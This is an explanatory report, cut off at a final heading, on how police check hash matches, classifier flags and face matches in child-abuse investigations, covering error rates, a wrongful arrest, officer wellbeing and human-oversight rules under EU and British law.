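# Human review of AI-assisted leads in police child-abuse investigations

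## How AI tools enter child-abuse investigations

Police who investigate child sexual abuse use software to find illegal images, sort them by severity, match the faces in them and analyze the accompanying messages. Some of this software is artificial intelligence, meaning a model trained on examples, while older tools only compare digital fingerprints. Both kinds make mistakes about files and people, so laws, courts and police policies call for a person to check the output before anyone acts on it.

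Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that show the sexual abuse of a child. Much of the CSAM that police hear about, in any country, reaches them through an American nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). US law requires American internet companies, which have users everywhere, to report the CSAM they find to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and each report is a tip. Much of what outsiders know about the path of a tip comes from *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) at Stanford, who interviewed 66 people and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. The paper lists only eight of the 66 as serving or former US police, so its stories of police practice are individual accounts and don't show how common a problem is.

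Nearly all documented police uses of AI concern sexual abuse that leaves a trace online. Physical abuse and neglect tend to come to light through a teacher, a doctor or a neighbour, with no file to scan. Of the 36 million tips NCMEC received in 2023, it sent 1,978 to local police as having no connection to the internet. The tools also help uncover some offline abuse indirectly. Google describes a tip about a single, already known image that led police to an account holder who was abusing children in their care, and to the rescue of three children.

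### How a company's software flags a file

US law requires social networks to report CSAM they find but not to look for it. Many companies scan uploads anyway. In the European Union, they need an exemption from privacy law to do so. That exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Press releases and statements* announced its return on 23 July. It now runs until April 2028 and leaves out certain end-to-end encrypted messages, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The number of tips depends heavily on who is scanning. During an earlier gap, which began in December 2020, tips about EU countries fell by about 58%.

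The simplest scan looks for an exact hash match. A program runs the file through a formula such as MD5, which turns any file into a 128-bit string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the chance that two unrelated files match by accident is around one in 3 × 10³⁸. The company compares the hash with a list of hashes of known CSAM. This involves no machine learning, so strictly speaking it isn't AI. The method fails if the file changes at all, even through the resizing that many sites do automatically on upload.

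Perceptual hashes still match after such changes because they are calculated from how the picture looks. Similar pictures get similar hashes, and the software measures how much two hashes differ. PDQ, an open-source method from Meta, produces 256-bit hashes, and the company using it decides how many bits may differ in a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies (fewer false negatives) but also more innocent pictures (more false positives). Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known method of this type. An interviewee told Grossman and colleagues that one company switched on PhotoDNA and within 90 minutes had so many hits, many of them false, that its few moderators would have needed eight months to review them.

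Neither method can find a picture that nobody has listed. For new material, companies use classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a file is to be CSAM. Each company sets a score above which it treats a file as suspect. At Google, specialist reviewers then confirm what the classifier flags. Once they confirm a file, the company can hash it, and any later identical copy will produce an exact match.

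An exact match and a classifier score can look much alike on a form, but an exact match usually means that a person has looked at an identical file and judged it illegal. NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies, and by the end of 2025 they had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A classifier can flag a file that perhaps nobody has seen except the person who made or uploaded it. A perceptual match falls between the two, because someone has seen a very similar picture.

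Not every hash list gets NCMEC's three reviews. Police officers and others complained to Grossman and colleagues that a match against some lists may not indicate CSAM, and one officer said that judges are more understanding when a file matches several lists instead of one or two. Such complaints are sometimes wrong. NCMEC staff described hashes that companies had disputed because the person looked adult, when NCMEC had already identified that person as a child. Even a perfect match doesn't show why someone sent the file, and many people share illegal images as crude jokes or out of outrage.

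### From the tip to a police unit

The company then files its tip, usually through an automated link. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the same interviews, lists what makes a tip usable: the file itself (not just its hash), the time of the incident, whatever the company knows about the offender and the victim, and the IP address of the upload. The IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, is the most important of these. In 2025, more than 10% of company tips contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place.

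NCMEC's staff try to locate the user and sometimes the child. They label new files with the children's apparent age and details such as violence, so that police can see which tips to open first. Hash matching then recognises any file they have labelled before, so they don't have to view it again. This avoids a lot of repeat viewing, since one child's images have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC leaves some files unopened because US courts disagree about when the authorities may open a file that nobody at the company has viewed.

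NCMEC labels a tip a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act on, and "informational" if it contains too little or if the image has gone viral. Tips about users abroad go to police in about 170 countries and territories. Tips about US users go to federal agencies or to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces. These regional units investigate tips themselves, pass them to local police or close them.

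*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imaginary task force detective, a composite drawn from interviews, who arrives at work to find eight new tips. Two concern a single decades-old image each, from uploaders whose names are probably fake. Tips like these rarely lead anywhere, but occasionally the uploader is abusing a child, and nothing in the tip shows when that is the case. The third contains a horrific new video. After half an hour on it, the detective notices that the username differs by one digit from a suspect's in an earlier tip, which has already been passed to a local force. Three more contain the same well-known meme. The seventh is a hash match, and when the detective gets a warrant to open the file, it is the same meme. The last is a chat in which someone, probably in West Africa, is blackmailing a local child over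 a nude picture.

### From an account to a person

A tip identifies an account, and police then have to identify the person using it. They can send the internet provider a subpoena, a legal demand for records, to learn which subscriber had the IP address at the time. They can then use a search warrant to compel the platform to hand over more data from the account. Police may need several subpoenas just to work out which force should handle the case. Companies previously had to keep the reported material for only 90 days, and a local officer's warrant often came later than that. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the period to a year.

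Each of these links can mislead. The subscriber is whoever pays the bill, and someone else in the house may have made the upload. A defence lawyer told Grossman and colleagues that some platforms never verify email addresses, so a user can register with a stranger's address. One officer kept receiving tips in which the dates of several password changes made him suspect that someone had hacked the account. The platform never wrote that it suspected a hack, so he still felt bound to investigate the original owner. In a recent case, the account had been hacked.

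If the records point to a household, police seek a warrant to search it and seize the phones and computers. Forensic software hashes the files on each device and compares them with the lists again. NCMEC's list is now included in software from Cellebrite, a maker of forensic tools, according to Forensic Magazine's *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List as Part of Your Digital Forensics*, which relies heavily on quotations from the company. British forces check devices against a national image database, whose tools can also match faces, objects and school uniforms, according to the Home Office's *Child Abuse Image Database (CAID)* (2024). Officers then grade the illegal images by severity, which in the UK means category A (the most severe), B or C. Files that match nothing on any list get particular attention because they may show a child whom nobody has found yet. Officers search these files for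 clues to the child's identity and location.

Investigators use other tools as a case proceeds. Face matching compares a face in an image with a collection of photographs and returns the most likely candidates. Message analysis searches chats for signs of grooming or blackmail, or for wording that links one tip to another. Translation software lets an investigator read a conversation in a language they don't know. Drafting tools turn notes or recordings into a first version of a police report.

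By the time a prosecutor reads the file, the tip matters little to the case. The prosecution depends mainly on the material on the devices and proof that the accused was using them at the time. Prosecutors often bring charges only for images that are already known, so that they don't have to prove the age of an unidentified person. A former public defender told Grossman and colleagues that out of 500 videos "they'll charge the 16 that are known content." Defence lawyers examine the tip much more closely, because if a court throws it out, the rest of the case may fail too.

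### Leads, evidence and review

A tip, a classifier score or a face match is an investigative lead. Police can use it to decide where to look, but it does not by itself justify an arrest or a charge. It becomes part of a case only after someone has opened the material, established what it shows and tied it to a person. A wrong lead can still help police obtain a search warrant, and a search of a family's home does damage even when officers find nothing.

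Human review here means that a person examines the underlying material and can reject the machine's output before anyone acts on it. A detective who reads "hash match" on a form and forwards the tip has not reviewed it. An NCMEC analyst may study an image closely and conclude that it is an old meme, but US law requires NCMEC to pass on every tip, so the analyst can only mark it "informational", not reject it.

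The same former defender gave an example of how viewing the material can change a case. A client was charged with possessing an illegal video, and the defender was uneasy about a guilty plea before anyone on the defence side had watched it. A colleague watched it and recognised an adult performer who specialised in playing younger roles. The case was dismissed. Grossman and colleagues don't record how the video was flagged, or whether anyone in the prosecution had watched it to check whether the performer was an adult, but the charge had reached plea discussions.

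### How many tips there are

NCMEC received 21.3 million tips in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Companies sent over 99% of the tips. Only about 300 companies sent any, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters. Meta's platforms have long sent the most. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), the tip line has received more than 226 million tips since it opened in 1998.

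These totals are a poor guide to how much abuse there is. They fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but Fight the New Drug, a group that campaigns against pornography, reports that NCMEC warned against taking the fall at face value. The earlier rise also calls for caution. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that tips had grown steadily over a decade, largely because the number of social media accounts had grown. Repeats also inflate the numbers. Fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Of the 1.5 million tips that year with some link to generative AI, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected CSAM in training data and supplied nothing that police could act on.

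NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational tips in 2025. Together these exceed the total number of tips, so some must be counted in both categories. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 as urgent. About 77% concerned uploads outside the United States and 9% concerned uploads inside it, while the origin of the rest was unknown.

Nine per cent is still a lot of tips for the American units, since NCMEC traced 1.9 million to a particular US state in 2025. The task forces received 908,762 in 2023, and although the two counts don't measure quite the same thing, the domestic load seems to have grown while the world total shrank. WRTV's *Hamilton County task force leading the fight against internet sex crimes* reports that one Indiana task force covering four counties had 612 tips in 2025, up from 427 the year before. Nationally, the task forces helped with about 203,000 investigations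 in fiscal year 2024, and more than 12,600 arrests followed, according to *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*, a page from OJJDP, the Justice Department office that funds them. Those figures include undercover work that began without a tip. Grossman and colleagues collected estimates that between 5% and 7.6% of tips end in an arrest.

A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 tips a year, or about eight every working day. Any one of them can lead to months of warrants, interviews and forensic work.

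## Why a person is asked to check the machine's output

The main reason to have a person check the labels attached to tips is that a wrong label can send police to the wrong home. Police also worry about files a machine misses, facts that no file contains, and who will explain a decision in court. Some of these worries justify human review better than others. But a detective with eight new tips a day would get through them faster by trusting the labels, and review has drawbacks for children who are waiting for help and for the officers who look at the files.

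### What a wrong accusation does

In April 2018, Greater Manchester Police arrested an innocent man on suspicion of downloading and distributing indecent images of a child. Some of his neighbours saw the arrest. Officers seized his devices and held him in a cell, and after a safeguarding meeting he could no longer see his grandchildren unsupervised. He lived with his daughter for about a year. In *NYP v (1) National Crime Agency (2) Greater Manchester Police* (2025), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepted that the arrest and investigation had profoundly damaged his life and mental health.

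The case began with a tip from Microsoft about one image in a OneDrive account. The UK's National Crime Agency assessed the image as category C and sent it to Manchester with the IP address. The internet provider named the man as the customer using that address at the time. Police then asked who held the OneDrive account, but arrested him before the answer came. It arrived five days later and named a stranger who lived nearby. Nobody has established where the error arose, and both Microsoft and the internet provider stood by their data.

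A person did look at the picture, and it was illegal. That check could not have protected the man, because the mistake occurred somewhere in linking the account to his name. Opening a file checks only one of the links between it and a suspect, and the harm of a false accusation is a reason to check all of them.

People introduce errors too. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from IPCO, the watchdog for British surveillance powers, describes a case in which a member of staff looking up an IP address selected 2019 instead of 2018, and police arrested an innocent customer. Computer Weekly's *Innocent people arrested following surveillance blunders, IPCO reveals*, which covers the watchdog's findings for 2017, reports that one mistyped digit can have the same effect.

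Few cases are recorded. Jacques (2022), in *Report published on use of covert powers*, counts four British errors that caused significant harm in 2020, three of them in cases about uploads of indecent images. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* mentions one wrongful arrest for 2023. But IPCO looks at errors in the use of surveillance powers, such as requests for internet records, and relies heavily on public bodies to report their own errors, so the true number of people wrongly suspected is probably higher.

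### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged file is innocent depends on both how accurate the classifier is and how rare illegal files are among those it scans. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1 in 1,000 is illegal, and its classifier catches 95% of illegal files and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. (These rates are illustrative.) It flags 950 of the 1,000 illegal files and 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged files, or about 9%, are illegal.

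When the same classifier scans a seized device with 10,000 files, 20% of them illegal, about 96% of its flags are right.

| | Company scanning uploads | Seized device |
|---|---|---|
| Files scanned | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Illegal files among them | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Illegal files flagged | 950 | 1,900 |
| Innocent files flagged | 9,990 | 80 |
| Illegal files missed | 50 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 96% |
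| Illegal files among those not flagged | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 80 |

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula, for detectors of AI-made pictures. If *p* is the share of files that belong to the category, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of all other files that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

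The share of CSAM in real uploads may be far lower than 1 in 1,000. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft identified CSAM in 0.00027% of the items it processed in 2023 and 2024, or about 1 in 370,000. This figure excludes any CSAM that Microsoft missed. At that rate, the classifier in the example would raise about 3,900 false flags for every true one.

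Precision is the share of flags that are right, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent files that get flagged. The Commission's report wrongly derives the second from the first when it says that Thorn, which makes a CSAM classifier, can set it to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". For a classifier that catches 95% of illegal files, both figures can be true only if about 9% of all the files are illegal. If 1 in 1,000 is illegal, a 0.1% false positive rate produces 950 right flags and 999 wrong ones per million files. Ignoring how rare the target is in this way is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that EU judges and legislators struggle to take account of it.

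Companies report much better results than 9%. Human reviewers rejected 0.54% of Google's hash matches in 2024 (10 out of 1,834) and 13% of the cases that Yubo, a social app, had flagged as new CSAM or grooming. Meta's figure of 0.12% isn't comparable, because it includes only the items Meta restored after users appealed. A strict threshold can keep such figures low while increasing misses, which the Commission's error figures don't include.

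How many wrong flags are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested software that detects whether a picture shows a child at all, so that developers can remove such pictures from the training data of image generators. The best method for captioned pictures caught 93.9% of those that showed a child, but only 35.2% of the pictures it flagged did show one. A wrong flag there means the developer loses a harmless training picture. The same error rate would be intolerable if each flag led to a police search.

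### What a missed file can cost

A missed file can leave a child with an abuser. *Characteristics and Behaviors of Anonymous Users of Dark Web Platforms* examined 53 suspects and found evidence that 34 of them (64%) had abused a child in person. For 23 (43%), there was evidence of both in-person abuse and possession of CSAM. These suspects used hidden platforms, and much of the evidence came from their own accounts, so the percentages don't carry over to someone who uploads one old image. *Predictive Ability of the Sexual Child Molestation Risk Assessment (SChiMRA+)* summarises research showing that people who offend only with CSAM tend to be less antisocial than those who also abuse children in person, and are more likely than in-person abusers to have no children. Neither source shows how often a missed file leaves a child with an abuser.

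The danger of missed files is also a poor argument for the usual kind of review, because a reviewer who opens only flagged files will catch false positives but never see a false negative. To find false negatives, someone has to open unflagged files. On the device in the example, an officer who opened 300 unflagged files at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one illegal file. A reviewer who did the same with the company's unflagged uploads would have a 1.5% chance. Spot checks therefore make sense on a suspect's device, while a company that wants to miss fewer illegal files has little choice but to lower its classifier's threshold.

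### Facts outside the file

*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 investigators at a British agency that was planning an AI tool. One said "Context is everything," and another complained that an existing tool produced many false positives. The agency kept the type of crime confidential, so the interviews may not concern child abuse, but context matters in child-abuse cases too. The picture alone is misleading in the cases of the shared meme and the adult performer who looked younger.

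The context also includes the law that applies. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024. Its staff viewed them and found 106,353 relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse. A company may have good reason to report something that isn't a crime in Germany, so the scanning software was not necessarily wrong about the rest.

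Messages are even harder for software to judge. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) warns that grooming-detection software is likely to misjudge ordinary sexual or intimate conversations, and could cast suspicion on innocent people such as sex workers. The training data often come from convicted offenders' cases, so a model might also learn to associate grooming with the way people talk in groups that are over-represented in prison. To limit the harm, the researchers adjusted each model until it wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent cases. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involved a predator, there would still be about ten false alarms for each predator.

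*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes how offenders combine real and AI-generated material, which makes it harder for police to tell whether there is a real child to find.

Some of the context a model lacks is simply more data, and a model that had the whole conversation and the relevant statute might judge many cases well. But the missing fact is often not in the data, which is the stronger argument for having a person check. A detective can find out how old a performer was, or who was at home when the upload took place.

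### Answering for the decision in court

A court may want to question someone about how police reached a conclusion. *Human(s) in the loop(s)* (Brandner and Louban, 2024) draws on interviews with German police to show how hard it can be to find the right person. Investigators often don't understand how the software works. Data analysts understand it better but may not know enough about the case to judge what a result means. Either may have to explain the findings in court, and it often appeared unclear who within the force was responsible.

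An officer who has opened an image, rather than just being named on a form as its reviewer, can tell the court what it shows, but probably can't explain why the software ranked it above another or what the software failed to flag. Being able to testify about what an image shows is a good reason for someone to view every image the prosecution relies on, but a much weaker reason to view everything else on the device.

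### What checking costs in time

The first argument for less review is that children are waiting for help. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that BKA officials are overwhelmed by the number of tips, and that the agency passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities from the 205,000 tips in 2024. Several tips can concern one suspect, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the backlog.

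Delay can also destroy evidence. Ten days after the wrongful arrest in Manchester, police asked Microsoft for the account's login history, which might have shown who made the upload. Microsoft kept such data for only 90 days and no longer had it. The police also gave urgency as a reason for the arrest. They told the Tribunal that they had waited seven weeks for corroboration and that children might have been at risk in the meantime.

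There was only one picture in that case, so viewing it cannot have caused much of the delay. The long waits were for records from companies. Seized devices, by contrast, may hold hundreds of thousands of files. The Home Office's 2019 announcement *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* put the speed of manual grading at up to 200 images an hour. At that rate, 100,000 images take 500 hours, or more than three months of one officer's full-time work. This plausibly delays the rescue of some children, although neither the Home Office nor the BKA figures show how many.

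### What viewing the material does to officers

According to *Practices and Policies Around Wellness*, which concerns the American ICAC task forces, investigators of online child exploitation have described intrusive thoughts, discomfort around children and less intimacy with their partners. *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse* (Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, to find out how common such problems are. Most staff in these studies did not have clinical-level symptoms, but roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the sample, had high or severe ones. In one set of interviews, 30 of 32 investigators said the work had not substantially harmed their wellbeing.

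Studies comparing online investigators with people in other jobs have had conflicting results. One study in the review found that online investigators had more burnout and secondary traumatic stress (symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress, caused by someone else's trauma) than social workers and people who interview abused children. Another found that online investigators were doing about as well as other police.

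The best evidence on whether more viewing does more harm comes from Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*. They surveyed 500 American investigators, forensic examiners and others who see CSAM at work. They concluded that the length, frequency and amount of viewing were not linked to poorer mental health, although their detailed results show a weak link between viewing many videos and symptoms of depression and anxiety. People who often saw violence beyond the sexual assault itself had slightly more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Having control over one's work and hearing how cases ended were both linked to better mental health, and these links were clearer than those between any measure of viewing and poorer mental health. More than a quarter of respondents had no control over the work they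 got.

These are correlations from a single survey, and Mitchell and colleagues recruited largely through task force meetings, mailing lists and training courses. The survey would have missed most officers who had already left because they couldn't bear the material, so it may understate the harm.

A smaller British survey adds little on this point. Easton, Synnott and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with the toll of child sexual abuse investigations*, surveyed 68 police staff in north-west England, only 30 of whom had ever seen abuse imagery. Two of the 68 had high secondary traumatic stress and one had high burnout. Six reported severe depression, about a tenth of those who answered that part of the survey.

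Severe symptoms in a fifth or more of a unit are reason enough to spare officers unnecessary viewing, such as looking again at files that colleagues have already graded. Some evidence also supports limiting exposure to violent material in particular. But the evidence doesn't show that officers' health improves with every image a machine saves them from viewing, and forces can give officers breaks, more control and news of how cases ended while still having a person check the machine's output.

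### The machine sorts and a person decides

Agencies usually try to keep the benefits of both software and human review. In 2019, the Home Office planned to have software sort images by severity before officers looked at them. Officers would still have to look at the images, but the rate of grading would rise from 200 to as many as 2,000 an hour. The investigators who spoke to Nowack and colleagues wanted a similar division of work, with the AI as "a good start" and a person finishing the task. The researchers trained several models for each category so that the tool would miss less, and left investigators to reject its mistakes.

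Human review takes far less time when a classifier narrows down the files first. In the upload example, the classifier reduces a million files to 10,940, which a person working at 200 an hour could view in about 55 hours instead of 5,000. But the faster rate in the Home Office's plan, 2,000 images an hour, would give an officer 1.8 seconds for each image, compared with 18 seconds at the old rate. A real check is harder at that speed because the officer has little time to disagree with the software, and automation bias already makes disagreement less likely.

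The compromise also does little to address files that nobody opens. If officers eventually open every file, sorting changes only the order of the work. If they stop after the 1,980 flagged files on the example device, they leave 8,020 unopened, including 100 that are illegal. The prosecution may not need those 100, since it already has 1,900 others, but a child who appears only in one of them may remain unidentified. That file would go unopened because it scored below a threshold someone chose, possibly long before police seized the device, and not because an officer decided to ignore it.

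A similar problem arises if officers accept the machine's grade for a flagged file without opening it. In 2019, the Home Office was still discussing with senior judges how prosecutors might use machine grading in court.

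## What laws and police policies require of the reviewer

The main EU, British and American rules on AI and automated decisions don't explicitly require an officer to open a file before acting on a label that software has given it. They use broader terms, such as "human oversight" and "meaningful human involvement", and police must decide what these require when a lead consists of a picture, an account and a name. Several of the rules also leave out either the software that flags CSAM or the officers who receive its flags.

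### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation that directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. Its rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The company that develops such a system (the provider) must build it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer), such as a police force, must supply those people. The European Commission's online guide to the Act gives the wording on two pages, *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

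Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system. The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 also requires them to have competence, training, authority and support. A force would therefore break the rules if its reviewer was untrained or had no power to reject a result.

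These are mostly things a person must be able to do. Neither article requires the overseer of an ordinary high-risk system to examine every output. But Article 26 requires a police force to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions require officers to open each flagged file, they could matter more in practice than Article 14 itself.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Before police act on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. Police are exempt only where EU or national law, not the force itself, considers this requirement disproportionate.

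The two-person check may be less strict than it sounds. According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, both people may work for the same organisation and one may be the officer who ran the search. It could be enough for the system's logs to record their checks automatically. Such a log would show that two officers had confirmed a match, but not how carefully either had compared the faces.

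Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation from a court, or from an administrative body whose decisions a court can review, to search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request fails, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exception would probably cover an officer who compares the face of an unknown abuser in a video with a set of custody photographs.

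As worded, the authorisation rule doesn't apply to a search for an unidentified child, because it mentions only suspects and convicted people. The two-person check would still apply to a match that identified the child. Police must record each use in the case file, whatever its purpose, and may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the match. Regulators can ask to see the record, but the article doesn't give the defence the same right, so the defence would have to rely on national disclosure rules.

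A breach of Article 14 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 14*. Such fines suit software companies better than police forces, and each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The Act also does not require courts to exclude evidence when police skip a check.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains. The new date for law enforcement uses is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Some older systems have even longer, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines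 on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate CSAM, and that ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

### Whether a CSAM classifier counts as high-risk

A police classifier that only flags CSAM probably doesn't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Apart from biometrics, the police uses it lists are software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detects lies, evaluates the reliability of evidence, assesses someone's risk of offending or profiles people during an investigation. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their behaviour.

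The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude two kinds of software from the category of evaluating evidence, though that category might seem the closest fit for a classifier. The first kind detects CSAM online "without evaluating the reliability of it as evidence". The second sorts suspected CSAM into new material, known material and deepfakes so that police officers can set priorities. The Commission reasons that such tools only filter a large volume of files for someone to examine later.

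The classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the software, so the same model can be high-risk for one use and not for another. Checking whether a picture collected as evidence is a deepfake counts as evaluating evidence. A deepfake detector would therefore be high-risk if its maker sold it for that purpose, but not if it only helped officers decide which files to open first. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because if a triage tool wrongly labels a picture of a real child as a deepfake, officers may leave it until last and never evaluate it.

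Other entries on the list may still cover a triage tool. The Commission expressly leaves open the possibility that one is high-risk because it assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim. Software that ranked tips by how likely a particular child was to suffer further abuse would closely resemble one of the draft's examples, a tool that estimates a person's risk of domestic violence. The Commission warns that if such a tool underestimates the risk and police rely on it too heavily, they may withhold protection from someone who needs it.

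Software that evaluates suspects is more clearly high-risk. *Law Enforcement*, a page of the same European Commission guide, includes two examples. One is a system for missing-child cases that analyses registered sex offenders living nearby, their movements and the types of children they have abused before. The other flags possible extremists based on their posts and contacts. By analogy, a tool that scored people as likely groomers based on how they write would also be high-risk.

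| What the police software does | Likely status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Flags suspected CSAM, or sorts it into new, known and deepfake for triage | Not high-risk on that ground alone |
| Finds duplicates, or translates and transcribes messages | Not an evaluation of evidence |
| Links similar crimes without evaluating individuals | Not high-risk |
| Tests whether a picture collected as evidence is a deepfake | High-risk |
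| Estimates a particular child's risk of future abuse | High-risk |
| Singles out likely suspects from personal data | High-risk |
| Matches an unknown face against a database | High-risk, with the two-person check |

The draft treats a CSAM classifier and a module that profiles suspects as one high-risk system if they work together and influence decisions about individuals, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. Requiring a person to check the output doesn't by itself make a system low-risk. Human involvement can help show that the software does only a narrow or preparatory task, but software that profiles people is always high-risk.

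Most flags come from companies, however, and the law-enforcement part of the list covers only systems for use by the police or on their behalf. A system that a platform uses to scan uploads for its own purposes would normally fall outside it, even if every flag went to the police.

All this could change, because the draft isn't binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

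### The older EU rule on automated decisions

Until December 2027, and afterwards for tools that aren't high-risk, the main EU safeguard is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's 2016 data protection law for police. It requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A national law may authorise such decisions only if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene.

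This rule covers more tools than the AI Act does. It applies to any automated processing of personal data, whether a flag came from a classifier or a simple hash match. But it requires much less of the reviewer and doesn't list what that person must understand or be able to do. It binds police through national laws, which vary. Data protection authorities and national courts handle breaches.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

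British law has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data Protection Act 2018 used to give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions by police and other law-enforcement bodies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that right with new sections, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Police may now take many significant decisions automatically if certain safeguards are in place.

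A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly serious adverse effect, on the person whose data police are using. An arrest clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether closing a tip is a significant decision about the child in the picture, who can also be harmed if the software is wrong.

A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define this phrase, but anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

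LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, says that human review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent. The report covers the general data protection regime rather than the police one, but both now use the same phrase.

By that standard, forwarding a tip based only on its label probably isn't meaningful involvement. An officer who opens the picture, knows the legal definition of CSAM and has the power to close the case is probably meaningfully involved, at least in assessing the picture. Officers grading images at the faster rate in the Home Office's 2019 plan would be harder to classify, since they would open every file but have hardly any time to reject a grade.

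The test wouldn't have helped the innocent man in Manchester. It only bars decisions made without human involvement, and in his case people checked the image and decided on the arrest too early.

When a significant decision is solely automated, the force normally has to tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. No one has to review the decision before the force acts on it. An exemption lifts these safeguards where that is necessary to avoid, for example, prejudicing a criminal investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement.

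Under the ordinary rule, a person reviews the decision only if the suspect asks, but under the exemption the force must arrange a review even without a request. Secrecy can be a good reason to use the exemption, since a suspect who hears about a planned search can wipe a phone. But looking at a single picture takes seconds and alerts nobody, so secrecy does not justify delaying that check. The Act gives no deadline for the later review, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for guidance and court rulings on what "reasonably practicable" means.

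The law restricts decisions based on face matches more tightly. Police may not base a solely automated decision even partly on sensitive data unless the person has given explicit consent or the law requires or authorises the decision. If police rely on consent, the decision must be based entirely on the data the person agreed to. Sensitive data include biometric data that police use to identify someone, and information about a person's sex life. The exemption for investigations removes only the ordinary safeguards, not this ban. Police therefore couldn't arrest someone on an unchecked face match and justify it by promising to review the match later, unless some other law authorised the decision.

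The data protection regulator can fine a force or order it to change its practices, and people who suffer damage can claim compensation. As in the EU, a breach doesn't automatically keep evidence out of a trial.

### British police policies and PoliceAI

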